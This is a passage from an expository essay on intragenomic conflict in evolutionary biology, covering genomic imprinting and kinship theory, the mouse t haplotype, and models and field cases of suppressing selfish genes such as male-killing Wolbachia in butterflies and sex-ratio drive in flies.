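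The *t* also seems to encourage mice to leave home. In the wild population, young carriers were more likely to leave than other young mice, and *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* supports the finding. Runge and colleagues simulated mice in 49 patches, where 30% of those that moved died on the way. The tendency to move could evolve separately on the *t* and on ordinary chromosomes. The *t* evolved to make its carriers leave more often, particularly when their patch was crowded. Leaving was beneficial because it helped carriers avoid mating with each other, which produces dying embryos, and avoid sperm competition, which is more common at high density.

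This looks like a driver becoming a trait distorter, and it is the strongest evidence here that drive can change the design of an animal's behaviour. But the model does not show that the rest of the mouse's genes would do better if it stayed. In the simulation, the *t* alone controls movement in a mouse with one copy, and the ordinary chromosome affects movement only in mice without the *t*. A carrier's other genes also lose copies when a female's embryos die or a male's sperm lose to a rival's, so they might gain if the mouse left. Measuring the conflict would require finding the rate of leaving that is best for the *t* and the rate that is best for the ordinary chromosome 17 paired with it in the same mouse.

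## How far genomic imprinting pulls the organism in two directions

A driver such as the mouse *t* haplotype conflicts with other genes by breaking the rules of inheritance, so defenders of a single objective can dismiss its gains as cheating. Imprinted genes follow those rules, yet the copies a child inherits from its mother and father can benefit from the child growing or behaving in different ways.

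### Parental marks on genes

Most genes work the same way whichever parent the copy came from. The first sign of exceptions came in the early 1980s, when biologists moved nuclei between fertilised mouse eggs to make embryos whose chromosomes came only from mothers or only from fathers. These embryos had two full sets of chromosomes but failed to develop normally, as *Challenges and emerging strategies for genome-wide evaluation of loss of imprinting* (2026) recounts.

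The copies differ in chemical marks that don't alter the DNA sequence, mainly methyl groups on the DNA and changes to the proteins that package it. Wilkins (2014), in *Genomic Imprinting of Grb10*, explains that developing eggs and developing sperm acquire marks at different genes. The early embryo removes most of the marks, but those at imprinted genes survive, and cells copy them whenever they divide.

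Imprinting marks last for only one generation. According to *The role and interaction of imprinted genes in human fetal growth* (2015), cells that will become eggs or sperm erase the old marks and add new ones that match the individual's sex. A gene copy that a man inherited from his mother may be silent throughout his life but active in his daughter, because she inherited it from her father.

Published counts of imprinted genes vary. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (2025) gives about 120 in humans, and *mRNA 3′ UTRs direct microRNA degradation to participate in imprinted gene networks* (2026) gives more than 200 in mice. Both counts are around 1% of genes or less. Many imprinted genes have one copy silenced only in certain tissues, and some express one copy more than the other without silencing either.

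### What each copy gains from a demanding fetus

David Haig's kinship theory explains why selection would favour imprinting. Suppose a mother has two mates, each equally likely to be the father of any of her children. A fetus can take extra nutrients from her, which adds B to its own reproduction and subtracts C from the total reproduction of her other children.

The fetus's maternal copy of a gene has a 1/2 chance of being in each of the mother's other children, so its net gain is B − C/2, where B is the benefit to the fetus and C is the cost to those children. The paternal copy is in another child only if that child has the same father and he passed on the same copy. Each of these conditions has a 1/2 chance of being met, so the paternal copy's net gain is B − C/4. If B is 1 and C is 3, the maternal copy loses 0.5 and the paternal copy gains 0.25. The two copies conflict whenever C is between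 two and four times B.

For an unmarked gene, the average relatedness applies, which is 3/8 here.

| Fathers of the mother's children | Maternal copy gains if C/B is below | Paternal copy gains if C/B is below | Unmarked gene gains if C/B is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two, equally likely | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| A different father for every child | 2 | Any value | 4 |

When all of a mother's offspring have the same father, the maternal and paternal copies of a gene do not conflict. *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* (2024) makes the same point about strict monogamy. The mother's genes would still gain from a more even division of food among her offspring, but that conflict is between her and them.

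The same reasoning applies beyond pregnancy to any trait that affects relatives on one side of the family. Wilkins gives the example of a maternal cousin, who is fairly closely related to one's maternal genes but unrelated to one's paternal genes. Full siblings and one's own descendants are exceptions, since one's maternal and paternal genes are equally related to them.

### Why one copy falls silent

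The theory also predicts which copy should be active. Suppose a gene makes a growth promoter, and the best combined output of the two copies is 100 units from the paternal copy's standpoint and 60 from the maternal copy's. Each copy starts by making 40, for a total of 80. Selection then favours a higher output from the paternal copy and a lower output from the maternal copy. Each increase by the paternal copy leads to a further decrease by the maternal copy, until the maternal copy makes nothing. Its output can't fall any further, so the paternal copy's output rises to 100 and stays there.

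Biologists call this principle "the loudest voice prevails". At a single gene, total expression settles at exactly the amount that is best for the copy that benefits from more, not at a compromise between the two copies. If the gene restrains growth, the maternal copy benefits from more expression, and the paternal copy falls silent. Active paternal copies should therefore tend to promote growth, and active maternal copies to restrain it.

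### Three growth genes in mice

The protein IGF2 makes fetal cells multiply. In *Parental imprinting of the mouse insulin-like growth factor II gene* (1991), geneticists disabled the protein's gene, *Igf2*, and bred the mutation through one parent at a time. Pups with a disabled paternal copy grew poorly and were born at about 60% of normal weight, while pups with a disabled maternal copy were normal. Pups with two disabled copies looked just like those with only the paternal copy disabled, so the maternal copy seems to contribute almost nothing to growth.

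*Igf2r* codes for a receptor that binds IGF2 and removes it from circulation. The mother's copy is the active one. Lau, Stewart and colleagues, in *Loss of the imprinted IGF2/cation-independent mannose 6-phosphate receptor*, found that mice with a disabled paternal copy developed normally. Those with a disabled maternal copy had more IGF2 in their blood and grew 25–30% larger than normal siblings, and most died around birth from heart defects. Hughes, Frago and colleagues (2013), in *Maternal Transmission of a Humanised Igf2r Allele*, gave mice a human version of the gene that worked poorly. The harm to pups that inherited it from their mothers depended on *Igf2*, which supports the idea that the receptor restrains growth by removing IGF2.

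*Grb10* codes for a protein that dampens growth signals inside cells. Unusually, the maternal copy is active in most of the body and the paternal copy in the brain. Pups without a working maternal copy weigh about 30% more at birth than their normal littermates, according to *Imprinted Grb10, encoding growth factor receptor bound protein 10, regulates fetal growth* (2024). Their livers are more than twice the normal size, but their brains are hardly larger than usual. Disabling the paternal copy has no obvious effect on brain size at birth, though it changes behaviour.

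All three genes affect growth in the direction that the theory predicts. So do *Mest* and *Peg3*, which are active from the father's copy and promote growth, and *H19*, which is active from the mother's copy and restrains it. The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret, because removing a gene shows which way it pushes growth but not how far apart the best birth weights are for the maternal and paternal copies. For example, a pup that overgrows and dies of a heart defect passes on neither its paternal nor its maternal genes.

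### A tug-of-war across many genes

The loudest-voice principle predicts the output of one gene, but birth weight depends on many. If the father's copy of *Igf2* makes more growth factor, selection on the mother's copy of *Igf2r* favours more receptor, which in turn favours still more growth factor. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* (Kennedy and Higginson, 2025) models where this escalation ends.

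In their model, a mother has a fixed resource to divide between an older and a younger child. A child that gets a share y of it gains 1 − (1 − y)² in reproduction, so each extra bit is worth less than the one before. For a gene in the older child, the best share for that child to take is

y = 1/(1 + r)

where r is the gene's relatedness to the younger child. If the two children always have different fathers, the best share is 2/3 for the older child's maternal copies and 1, the whole resource, for its paternal copies. Both sets of copies pull the share towards their own best value, and the pulling damages the body. The damage is λk², where k is the average of the two efforts and λ sets how dangerous pulling is.

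With λ at 0.1, the paternal copies evolve an effort of 0.57 and the maternal copies an effort of 0.77. With λ at 0.3, the efforts fall to 0.12 and 0.32. The older child takes 80% of the resource in both cases, so greater danger only stops the escalation sooner.

An unmarked gene in the older child would have an average relatedness of 1/4 to the younger one, so its best share is 1/(1 + 1/4), which is also 80%. The two shares match whatever the chance that the children share a father. In this version of the model, the tug-of-war therefore gives the child the same share as a single objective based on average relatedness would, but the child loses some of its health.

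The match depends on two assumptions. The first is that the younger child gains nothing when the older one is harmed. If a damaged or dead fetus frees food for later siblings, the maternal copies have less to lose from escalating, and the older child's share falls to as little as 75%. The second is that neither set of copies acts first. If the paternal copies act earlier in development and pulling is dangerous, the maternal copies have little room to respond safely, so selection on them favours holding back. With λ at 0.5, the older child would then take 89%.

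Kennedy and Higginson suggest that some developmental failures, such as early miscarriage, may be side effects of this kind of escalation. But they acknowledge that biologists don't yet know how the danger to the body grows with escalation in any real conflict.

### Missing copies in human disorders

Steven Frank and Bernard Crespi argued that imprinting can cause damage because two strong, opposed pulls leave the body precariously balanced. If one pull fails, growth may overshoot even the value that is best for the other side. Some human disorders seem to fit this pattern. A child who inherits both copies of a chromosome from one parent, or lacks a group of imprinted genes from one parent, has two active copies of some genes, or none, instead of one. The disorders often come in opposite pairs. For example, children with Beckwith–Wiedemann syndrome tend to overgrow, whereas those with Silver–Russell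 syndrome are unusually small.

Children who lack the paternal copies of certain genes on chromosome 15 have Prader-Willi syndrome. As babies they have weak muscles and suck poorly, and in early childhood they develop an appetite that is very hard to satisfy. Children who lack a working maternal copy of a gene in the same region have Angelman syndrome. They have severe learning disabilities and little or no speech, and most have seizures.

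The poor sucking fits the kinship theory, because the missing paternal genes, when present, should make a baby demand more milk. Wilkins treats the effects of imprinted genes on suckling and weaning as an extension of the conflict in the womb. The later overeating is harder to explain, since on the simplest version of the theory a child without these genes should demand less. One possible reply is that a child who is keen on other food takes less milk from its mother, but an explanation that covers both too little appetite and too much is hard to refute.

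Most of the other symptoms provide little evidence about conflict. Seizures, for example, benefit neither the maternal nor the paternal copies, and show only that normal brain development needs the missing gene. The disorders are better evidence that imprinted genes affect motivation, especially hunger, than that selection on the two parents' copies favours different motivations.

### Parental origin in ordinary human variation

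Hofmeister, Cavinato and colleagues (2025) examined whether parental origin matters in people without such disorders. In *Parent-of-origin effects on complex traits in up to 236,781 individuals*, they studied 109,385 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Most had no parent in the database, so they used DNA shared with more distant relatives to separate the two sides of each person's family, and then the X chromosome and mitochondrial DNA to identify the mother's side.

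Across 59 traits, researchers found more than 30 cases in which a variant's effect depended on the parent it came from. In 19 of these, the variant raised a trait when it came from one parent and lowered it when it came from the other. One variant raises the odds of type 2 diabetes by about 14% when it comes from the father and lowers them by about 9% when it comes from the mother. An ordinary genetic survey would tend to miss such variants because the two effects cancel out. Of the findings they could test in Estonian and Norwegian data, 87% replicated.

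All 19 opposite effects concerned growth or metabolism, as the kinship theory predicts. However, many of the traits overlap, so the 19 reduce to seven independent pairs of variant and trait. Some of the opposite effects may also have arisen without either parent's copy evolving to oppose the other. For example, a variant that affects triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, seems to influence two neighbouring genes, one active from the mother's copy and the other from the father's, so its effect may depend on which parent it came from.

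For most traits, parent-of-origin effects accounted for only a modest share of heritable variation compared with ordinary genetic effects. This limits how much parental origin explains differences between people today, but not how far imprinted genes have shifted a trait in everyone, because a shift that all people share would not show up as variation.

### Impulsive mice

Conflict over motives should appear in the brain, and the best-known test compares *Grb10* with *Nesp*, which is active from the mother's copy in some of the same brain regions. Dent, Humby and colleagues (2018), in *Impulsive Choice in Mice Lacking Paternal Expression of Grb10 Suggests Intragenomic Conflict*, let 23 male mice choose between a small helping of condensed milk after one second and a helping twice as large after one, eight or sixteen seconds. All the mice chose the large helping less often as the delay grew,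 but those without a working paternal copy of *Grb10* still chose it more often than their normal littermates. In an earlier experiment with the same task, mice without maternal *Nesp* were more impulsive than normal mice.

Dent and colleagues call this the first direct evidence that intragenomic conflict affects adult behaviour, but the evidence is thin. The two groups already differed in the first part of the session, when both helpings came after one second, and the difference didn't grow reliably with the delay, so the mice may have differed in how they valued the milk as well as in patience. The theory also requires that a mouse's patience affect its maternal and paternal relatives differently, or affect the two copies' chances in some other way, and the experiment didn't test this. In one model, the copies may gain from different levels of risk in reproduction. In *Mice lacking paternal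 expression of imprinted Grb10 are risk‐takers*, Dent, Rienecker and colleagues (2020) reported that such mice took more risks in a test with a predator's smell but were no more willing than normal mice to explore a new place.

A larger study did not replicate another finding about *Grb10*. An earlier study had reported that male mice without the paternal copy were socially dominant, because they were less likely to back down when they met another mouse in a narrow tube. Rienecker, Chavasse and colleagues (2019), in *Detailed analysis of paternal knockout Grb10 mice*, tested both sexes at three ages and found no sign of dominance in mice that lived in groups. When they isolated mice for 30 days, as the earlier researchers had done, males without the paternal copy won only 22% of their matches, the opposite of the original result, and females without it won 72%.

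Some clear effects on behaviour don't match the simplest predictions of the kinship theory. *Genomic imprinting and its effects on postnatal growth and adult metabolism* (2019) reports that mothers without a working paternal copy of *Peg1* (also called *Mest*) or *Peg3* build poorer nests, take worse care of their pups and have trouble releasing milk, and that more of their pups die even when the pups themselves are normal. The kinship theory gives no direct reason for a mother's maternal and paternal copies to conflict over her care of her pups, because she is equally likely to pass on either copy.

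### Worker bees

Honey bees allow a sharper prediction. A queen mates with many males, and each male has only one set of chromosomes, which he passes on whole to every daughter. If ten males father equal numbers of workers, a worker's paternal gene has only a 1/10 chance of being in another randomly chosen worker, whereas her maternal gene has a 1/2 chance. When a colony loses its queen, some workers lay their own eggs, which uses resources that other workers' offspring could have had. Selection should favour laying more strongly for paternal genes than for maternal genes.

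The results have been mixed. *A Search for Parent-of-Origin Effects on Honey Bee Gene Expression* (2015) reported 46 gene transcripts whose activity depended on parental origin, but many were biased towards the mother's copy. The bees came from crosses between European and Africanized strains, and incompatibility between the strains distorted the pattern. Galbraith and colleagues found that paternal copies were more active in workers that laid eggs than in sterile ones, as Haig's theory predicts. *Parent of origin gene expression in the bumblebee, Bombus terrestris* (2020) describes both sets of results and concludes that its own bumblebee data support the theory.

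These studies measure which parent's copy of a gene is active in bees that behave differently, but they do not switch off a copy to see how behavior changes. Biologists also disagree about whether this bias in insects works through the same kind of mark as imprinting in mammals and plants.

### Rival explanations of imprinting

An imprinted gene would not by itself be a sign of conflict if imprinting evolved for some other reason. There are at least thirteen hypotheses about the origin of imprinting. They have to explain why an organism would silence a working copy of a gene and so lose its protection against a harmful mutation in the other copy.

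The main rival of the kinship theory is the coadaptation theory, which Wolf and Hager (2006) set out in *A Maternal–Offspring Coadaptation Theory for the Evolution of Genomic Imprinting*. A mother and her young interact closely, and the versions of a gene that are active in each may work better together if they match. An offspring that silences its father's copy expresses only a version that its mother also carries. On this account, imprinting makes the offspring a better fit for its mother without conflict. Selection acts on which version of the gene is expressed, rather than on the amount of gene product as in the kinship theory.

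*Grb10* provides the best evidence for coadaptation. In nursing mice, its activity in the mother's mammary tissue increases milk supply, while its activity in the pup reduces demand. In *Developmental Programming Mediated by Complementary Roles of Imprinted Grb10* (2014), Cowley and colleagues separated the two effects by giving pups to foster mothers. Pups without the gene grew too large, and normal pups whose mothers lacked it stayed small. When both mother and pup lacked it, the pups reached normal size.

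Wilkins points out that this balance matters for evolution only if ordinary mutations change the gene's activity in mother and pup together. If separate switches control the two tissues, the effects may cancel by coincidence. Even if the effects did coadapt, they could have done so after imprinting evolved. Comparing species might show which came first. In the tammar wallaby, *Grb10* is active in many tissues but does not appear to be imprinted. That would fit coadaptation if the wallaby's gene has the same paired effects on milk and growth, but nobody knew its function there.

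If conflict over food from the mother drives imprinting, then imprinting should evolve wherever offspring with active paternal genes feed from their mother's body. It occurs in placental mammals and marsupials, and in flowering plants, which feed their embryos through a tissue with genes from both parents. Researchers have not found it in egg-laying mammals or birds. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Independent origin of genomic imprinting in placental fish*, looked for it in the black-stripe livebearer, a fish whose family has evolved placentas at least nine times. Its young weigh seven times as much at birth as the egg did at fertilisation.

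Zhang and colleagues inbred two lines of the fish and crossed them both ways, so that each line supplied the mothers in one cross and the fathers in the other. They measured which parent's copy of each gene was more active. A gene is probably imprinted if the same parent's copy is more active in both crosses, but not if the same line's copy is. They identified 84 protein-coding genes with a parental bias in the placenta, 55 towards the mother's copy and 29 towards the father's. Only 14 of these met the same standard in the body of the embryo.

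One of the maternal genes is a fish version of *Grb10*. Two neighboring genes on the chromosome are *dpp4*, which is active mainly from the father's copy, and *gcga*, which is active mainly from the mother's. In mammals, the product of *gcga* limits nutrient transport across the placenta, and the product of *dpp4* inactivates that product. *Igf2* and *Igf2r* have the same arrangement, although Zhang and colleagues infer the genes' roles in fish from what they do in mammals.

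The fish strongly support a link between imprinting and feeding from the mother, because their placenta evolved separately from ours. They don't rule out Wolf and Hager's coadaptation theory, which also concerns mothers and offspring and would explain why maternal bias is more common. But that theory explains why paternal copies are silent, so the 29 genes with a bias towards the father need another explanation. A placental lizard may be a counterexample to the kinship theory, since earlier researchers found no imprinting there in genes that mammals imprint. However, their search may have been too narrow. A search of the fish limited to genes imprinted in mammals would have missed most of its 84 genes, because only a few have imprinted relatives in mammals.

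### Which traits the copies contest

The case for conflict is strongest for traits that determine how much a fetus takes from its mother. Disabling the mother's or the father's genes for these traits changes birth weight by 25–40%, in opposite directions, and separate lineages have evolved imprinting in the tissue that feeds the offspring. Human data on metabolism and body fat after birth also show opposite effects, but these are small. Among motives, an infant's drive to suckle is the most likely to show conflict, since it continues the conflict over the mother's food. For adult motives such as patience, dominance and care of the young, the evidence comes from a few mouse genes whose effects are small, have failed to replicate or don't match the theory.

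The theory predicts no conflict between maternally and paternally inherited gene copies over traits such as eyesight, which mainly benefit the body that has them, or over care for one's own children. In humans, it predicts that conflict over behaviour is strongest towards half-siblings and towards relatives on only one side of the family. Nobody has yet measured how far such behaviour is from the best value for either set of copies, or from the compromise that suits unimprinted genes. In 2014 Gardner formally analysed whether such a compromise counts as a single objective.

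## Whether the rest of the genome suppresses selfish genes

Conflict over a trait has little effect on the organism if other genes soon suppress it. Egbert Leigh argued in *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971) that they usually do. An element that gains by harming the body lowers the reproduction of most other genes in that body, so selection on those genes favours silencing it. According to Scott and West, the image of a parliament of genes first appeared in Leigh's book. He later wrote that the majority "will combine against any member which pursues its selfish advantage" (quoted in Veller 2022, *Mendel's First Law*).

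The number of loci where selection favours silencing a distorting gene matters because a suitable mutation could arise at any of them. These loci usually far outnumber those that gain from the distortion.

Leigh supported the argument by showing that selection could favour a suppressor of a gene that distorts the sex ratio. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so members of the rarer sex leave more offspring on average. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* traces this reasoning to Fisher in 1930 and to Carl Düsing in 1884. Suppose a driving X chromosome has left a population with 300 females and 100 males. If they produce 600 young, the average female has two and the average male has six. Carriers of an autosomal gene that silences the driver have sons again, and each son will leave about three times as many young as a daughter would.

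This shows that a suppressor can spread, but silencing may reduce fitness, suppressors may arise late, and distorters may change in the meantime. Scott and West built their 2019 model to find out how much these complications matter.

### When a suppressor spreads

Every individual in the model starts with the trait value that is best for most of its genes. Then a distorter appears that shifts the trait by an amount k. Carriers lose a fraction c of their offspring, but a parent with one copy passes the distorter to (1 + d)/2 of its young, and both c and d grow with k. The distorter invades under the same condition as any other driver, c < d(1 − c), and then spreads to the whole population. There is then no other allele to displace, so the distorter gains nothing more, but every individual still loses a fraction c of its offspring.

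Now a suppressor arises on a different chromosome. It silences the distorter completely but reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a fraction s. Carriers leave (1 − s)/(1 − c) times as many offspring as everyone else, so the suppressor spreads if s is less than c.

In one of Scott and West's illustrations, suppressing a distorter reduces offspring by 15% (s = 0.15). A distorter with a k of 0.2 reduces its carriers' offspring by about 8%, so silencing it would do more harm than tolerating it, and the trait stays slightly distorted. A distorter with a k of 0.4 reduces its carriers' offspring by about 23%. A suppressor's carriers then leave 0.85/0.77, or about 1.10, times as many offspring as others, so the suppressor spreads.

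The distorter's fate depends on when the suppressor is active. If the suppressor works only in bodies that contain the distorter, silencing reduces the fitness of those bodies alone. The distorter has lost its transmission advantage, so it declines until it is gone. If the suppressor is always active, it reduces every body's fitness equally, whether or not the distorter is present, and the silenced distorter can persist. In both cases the trait returns to its original value.

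Distorters also tend to get stronger. Suppose d equals k and c equals k/2, as in one of Scott and West's simulations. Selection on the distorter then favours larger values of k, up to 1, at which carriers lose half their offspring. If suppression reduces fitness by 10%, selection favours it once k exceeds 0.2. A distorter that starts at a k of 0.1 is too weak for suppression to be favoured, but stronger versions replace it until one passes 0.2. A distorter escapes suppression only if the value of k that selection favours for it is below this threshold.

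That step assumes that one suppressor works equally well against the original distorter and its stronger descendants, and that it reduces its carrier's fitness by the same amount in both cases. A mutation that both strengthened the distorter and hid it from the suppressor would restart the conflict.

### How far traits are distorted on average

Even if every strong distorter eventually meets a suppressor, traits could spend much of their history distorted. To estimate how much, Scott and West divide the genome, for each trait, into the genes that gain from shifting it in a particular direction and the genes that lose. They use Leigh's names for the two groups, the cabal and the commonwealth. The average distortion over time is approximately

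kθρ_D / ((1 − θ)ρ_S)

Again, k is the size of the shift that an active distorter causes, and θ is the cabal's share of all loci. ρ_D is the chance per generation that a given locus in the cabal produces a new distorter, and ρ_S is the chance that a given locus in the commonwealth produces the matching suppressor.

The formula comes from comparing two waiting times. In a genome of γ loci, a new distorter appears every 1/(θγρ_D) generations, and its suppressor follows after 1/((1 − θ)γρ_S) generations. The trait is distorted by k only until the suppressor appears. Dividing the suppressor's waiting time by the distorter's gives the share of time the trait is distorted. Because γ cancels, genome size doesn't affect this share, and neither does a higher mutation rate if it speeds up distorters and suppressors equally.

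With a k of 0.6, equal mutation rates and 4% of the genome in the cabal, the average distortion is 0.6 × 0.04/0.96 = 0.025, but the distortion varies widely over time. Scott and West use an example with a million loci and a mutation rate of 1 in 100 billion per locus per generation. At those rates, a new distorter would appear every 2.5 million generations on average, and the trait would then be off by the full 0.6 for about 104,000 generations until a suppressor arose.

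Scott and West estimated θ by counting genes in three real cases. The last column below is calculated from the formula with k = 0.6 and equal mutation rates. The bottom row is hypothetical.

| Cabal | Shift it gains from | θ | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y chromosome of the fruit fly *D. melanogaster* | More sons | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Plasmids (mobile rings of DNA) in the bacterium *E. coli* | More production of substances that help neighbouring cells | 0.036 | 0.022 |
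| X chromosomes and mitochondria in women | More daughters | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Half of any genome | Any | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The weak point is the assumption that suppressors and distorters arise at equal rates. If suppressors arise ten times less often per locus than distorters do, the average for women's X chromosomes and mitochondria rises from 0.025 to 0.25. Cosmides and Tooby's objection to Leigh applies here, because the matching suppressor mutation may not be available.

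The model also covers less than its conclusion might suggest. It leaves out transmission distorters such as SD and transposable elements because these can spread without pulling any trait away from the organism's best value, but they still harm the animals that carry them.

Scott and West's model begins with a population already at its best trait value. They say they studied how adaptations are maintained, not how they emerge. The model therefore doesn't address Birch's doubt about whether selection reliably brings organisms close to the best available design.

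### Sex ratios in flies

Biologists have known of sex-ratio distorters for a century. Ferree and Barbash (2007), in *Distorted Sex Ratios*, describe how Gershenson bred flies from 19 wild females caught near Moscow in 1925. Most of the cultures had equal numbers of each sex, but several were badly skewed, and one group had 87 females and 7 males. Gershenson traced the skew to the fathers' X chromosome.

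In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, a suppressor arose from a copy of the distorter it suppresses. Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, identified a distorter on the X chromosome called *Dox*. A copy of *Dox*, made through RNA, landed on an autosome and became the suppressor *Nmy*, short for "not much yang". *Nmy* seems to work by RNA interference, in which RNA that matches a gene's message causes the cell to destroy that message. Starting from a copy of the distorter presumably makes a suppressor much easier to evolve. Scott and West think silencing one gene this way has a negligible effect on fitness, which would put s well below c for any distorter that mattered.

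They also test their model against earlier work on flies. Wild populations of *D. simulans* with stronger distorters have stronger suppression. Laboratory populations of *D. simulans* and *D. mediopunctata* evolved suppression when exposed to a driving X. In some wild populations of *D. simulans*, the driving X became rarer after suppression was complete, as the model predicts for a suppressor that is active only when needed. Crosses between *Drosophila* species have produced hybrids with skewed sex ratios because crossing separates distorters from the suppressors that had hidden their effects.

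The laboratory experiments show that selection for suppression is strong. They are weaker evidence about ρ_S, because a laboratory population doesn't last long enough to accumulate many new mutations, and the suppressors probably came from variants the flies already had. The hybrids are better evidence, because both the distorter and its suppressor arose and spread in nature. They also show that a species with a normal sex ratio may have had a distorted one in the past.

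The ancient driving X of *D. pseudoobscura*, which seems to have no suppressor, remains a counterexample in the same genus.

### Butterflies without males

The fullest record of suppression in the wild comes from the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina*. Many females carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside cells and passes from mothers to their offspring, as mitochondria do. One strain kills male embryos. Males don't pass the bacterium on, so killing them doesn't reduce its spread, and may increase it if their sisters get more food.

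In Southeast Asia, infected female butterflies nevertheless have about as many sons as daughters. Hornett, Charlat and colleagues (2006), in *Evolution of Male-Killer Suppression in a Natural Population*, found out why by mating infected females from the Philippines with males from Moorea, in French Polynesia, where the bacterium does kill sons. They mated the daughters with Moorean males too, and repeated this each generation, halving the share of Philippine nuclear genes each time. The first generation had 39 sons and 29 daughters, the second 44 and 94, and the third 32 and 139. A line from Thailand gave similar results. The bacterium could still kill sons, but the butterflies' own genes had been blocking it. The numbers fit a single dominant suppressor.

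Scott and West cite this study for the claim that suppressors can reach every member of a population in as few as five generations. The suppressor spreads more slowly in Hornett and colleagues' own simulations, taking 48 generations to rise from a frequency of 1% to 95% if 90% of females carry the bacterium, and 55 generations if 80% carry it.

The recovery in Samoa was closer to the faster figure. In 2001, 99% of females there carried the male-killing bacterium and there was one male per 100 females, so the average male fathered 100 times as many young as the average female produced. By 2006 the sexes were nearly equal in number. *Sex determination systems as the interface between male-killing bacteria and their hosts* reports that this recovery took fewer than ten generations and describes a similar one in a lacewing.

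The suppressor took a long time to appear but then spread quickly. The Samoan imbalance had lasted at least a century when a butterfly carrying the suppressor arrived from elsewhere and ended it. In Borneo, the male-killer had infected more than 90% of females for over 80 years before suppression spread. Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues (2019), in *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina*, assume ten generations a year and put the delay at 800 to 1,000 generations. The review that describes the Samoan recovery assumes about four a year, which would make the delay in Samoa closer to 400. By comparison, insects evolved resistance to DDT within ten years of its first use, despite weaker selection.

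Reynolds and colleagues tested whether the delay was because suppression needs mutations in several parts of the genome. They bred a family in which only some offspring inherited the suppressor, and they tracked markers on all 31 chromosomes. All seven surviving sons had the Philippine version of chromosome 25, and no more than five shared any other Philippine chromosome, so one region is enough for suppression. Reynolds and colleagues conclude that suppression took either several changes within that region or a single very rare one, and suspect a gene that helps to determine sex.

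This casts doubt on the assumption that the rest of the genome is sure to suppress selfish genes quickly because so many genes would benefit. Thousands of genes in the butterfly would have gained from more sons, but perhaps only one region could produce them.

In other populations, suppression has not spread. Male *H. bolina* have been extremely scarce on Tahiti since 1930. In the African butterfly *Acraea encedon*, surveys in the 1920s, in 1970 and in 2000 all found populations with about 20 females per male. In the fly *Drosophila pseudotakahashii*, a suppressor exists but has stayed rare. *One strain may hide another* infers its rarity from finding the killer strain in the wild only in females that had no sons.

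Such cases probably make suppression look rarer than it is. Biologists notice a male-killer when sons are missing, so they overlook one that the host has suppressed, and Hornett and colleagues suggest that the known killers may be the ones not yet suppressed. How often the sex ratio is distorted depends on the delay before suppression relative to the time between new distorters. A delay of 1,000 generations would leave the sex ratio distorted 1% of the time if a new distorter arrived every 100,000 generations, and 20% if one arrived every 5,000. The butterfly data provide an estimate of the delay but not of the interval between distorters.

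### Plants without pollen

Some selfish mitochondrial mutations stop flowering plants from making pollen. They gain because the plant can put the resources it saves into seeds. Biologists call this condition cytoplasmic male sterility and call the nuclear genes that reverse it restorers.

Suppose a population has 80 plants without pollen, which make 12 seeds each, and 20 normal plants, which make 10. The normal plants father all 1,160 seeds, or 58 each. A mitochondrial gene does better in a plant without pollen because it gets into 12 seeds instead of 10. At a given nuclear locus, a plant without pollen passes on six copies of each of its two alleles, while a normal plant passes on 34, five through its own seeds and 29 through its pollen. A restorer, a nuclear gene that restores pollen production, would therefore spread very fast, even if the plant lost a good part of its seed as a result.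 The advantage is far smaller while plants without pollen are rare, because pollen is then plentiful.

Hornett and colleagues report that most distorters of this kind, and most driving sex chromosomes, occur alongside suppressors. In some cases the distortion appears only when biologists cross different populations, because the offspring inherit one population's mitochondria but lack its suppressors. In other species, such as thyme, plants with and without pollen grow side by side, so suppression is incomplete.

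### What suppression costs

Scott and West's case for effective suppression depends on suppression having a small fitness cost. Veller examined a driver that harms only individuals with two copies, which their model leaves out, and found that even slight costs can keep most of the genome from evolving suppression.

Suppose a driver has a d of 0.05 and individuals with two copies have 10% lower fitness. The driver settles at half of all copies of the gene. A suppressor on another chromosome restores fair inheritance, so it ends up in slightly fewer offspring that also have the driver, and therefore in slightly fewer of the bodies that the driver harms. This indirect advantage is about 0.125% per generation. A suppressor that arises right beside the ordinary allele on the same chromosome stays with that allele, so it never ends up in a body with two copies of the driver. Its advantage is 2.5%,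 20 times larger.

If silencing this driver reduces a carrier's offspring by 0.5%, a suppressor can therefore spread only from the driver's own neighbourhood, which Veller calls the party of genes, as opposed to the parliament. When silencing doesn't reduce offspring, the larger number of loci on other chromosomes can make up for the weaker selection on each. In the simplest version of the model, where chromosomes don't swap segments, most suppressors come from other chromosomes if the species has more than 1 + 1/(2d) chromosomes, which is 11 for a d of 0.05 and two for a d of 0.5. Suppression by the parliament therefore works well against strong drivers and poorly against weak ones, as Scott and West also found for trait distorters.

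Unlike other parts of the genome, a driving X chromosome does not benefit from suppressing its drive. A suppressor on that X would only prevent its own preferential transmission, so suppression has to come from elsewhere in the genome.

Silencing can also cause damage. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, describe simulations of transposable elements in which the chemical marks that silence an element spread to nearby genes and disrupt them. They add that suppression often limits the expression of a conflict without removing its source, so silencing one transposable element leaves many others. An organism whose traits are all near their best values may still have lower fitness because of the defences that keep them there.

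### Large factions and the two parental genomes

By Scott and West's definition, the organism's interest is that of the majority, so θ can't exceed one half. Their reassuring results weaken as θ approaches that limit. Several distorters are then often active at once, and their interactions affect the outcome. Distorters that each need their own suppressor raise the average distortion above the formula's value, especially when the genome is bigger or the mutation rate is higher. The average falls below that value with cruder distorters, which interfere with each other and can be partly silenced by suppressors aimed at other distorters. Scott and West regard this as a minor worry because the factions they measured are so small.

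However, half of a child's autosomal genes come from each parent. If the maternal and paternal copies formed opposing factions, neither would have a clear majority.

Scott and West avoid this by defining the commonwealth differently. In their model of imprinting, a gene that is active only when it comes from the mother makes its carrier help others more than is best for the unimprinted genes, which form the commonwealth. As in their other cases, weak distortion survives and strong distortion selects for a suppressor.

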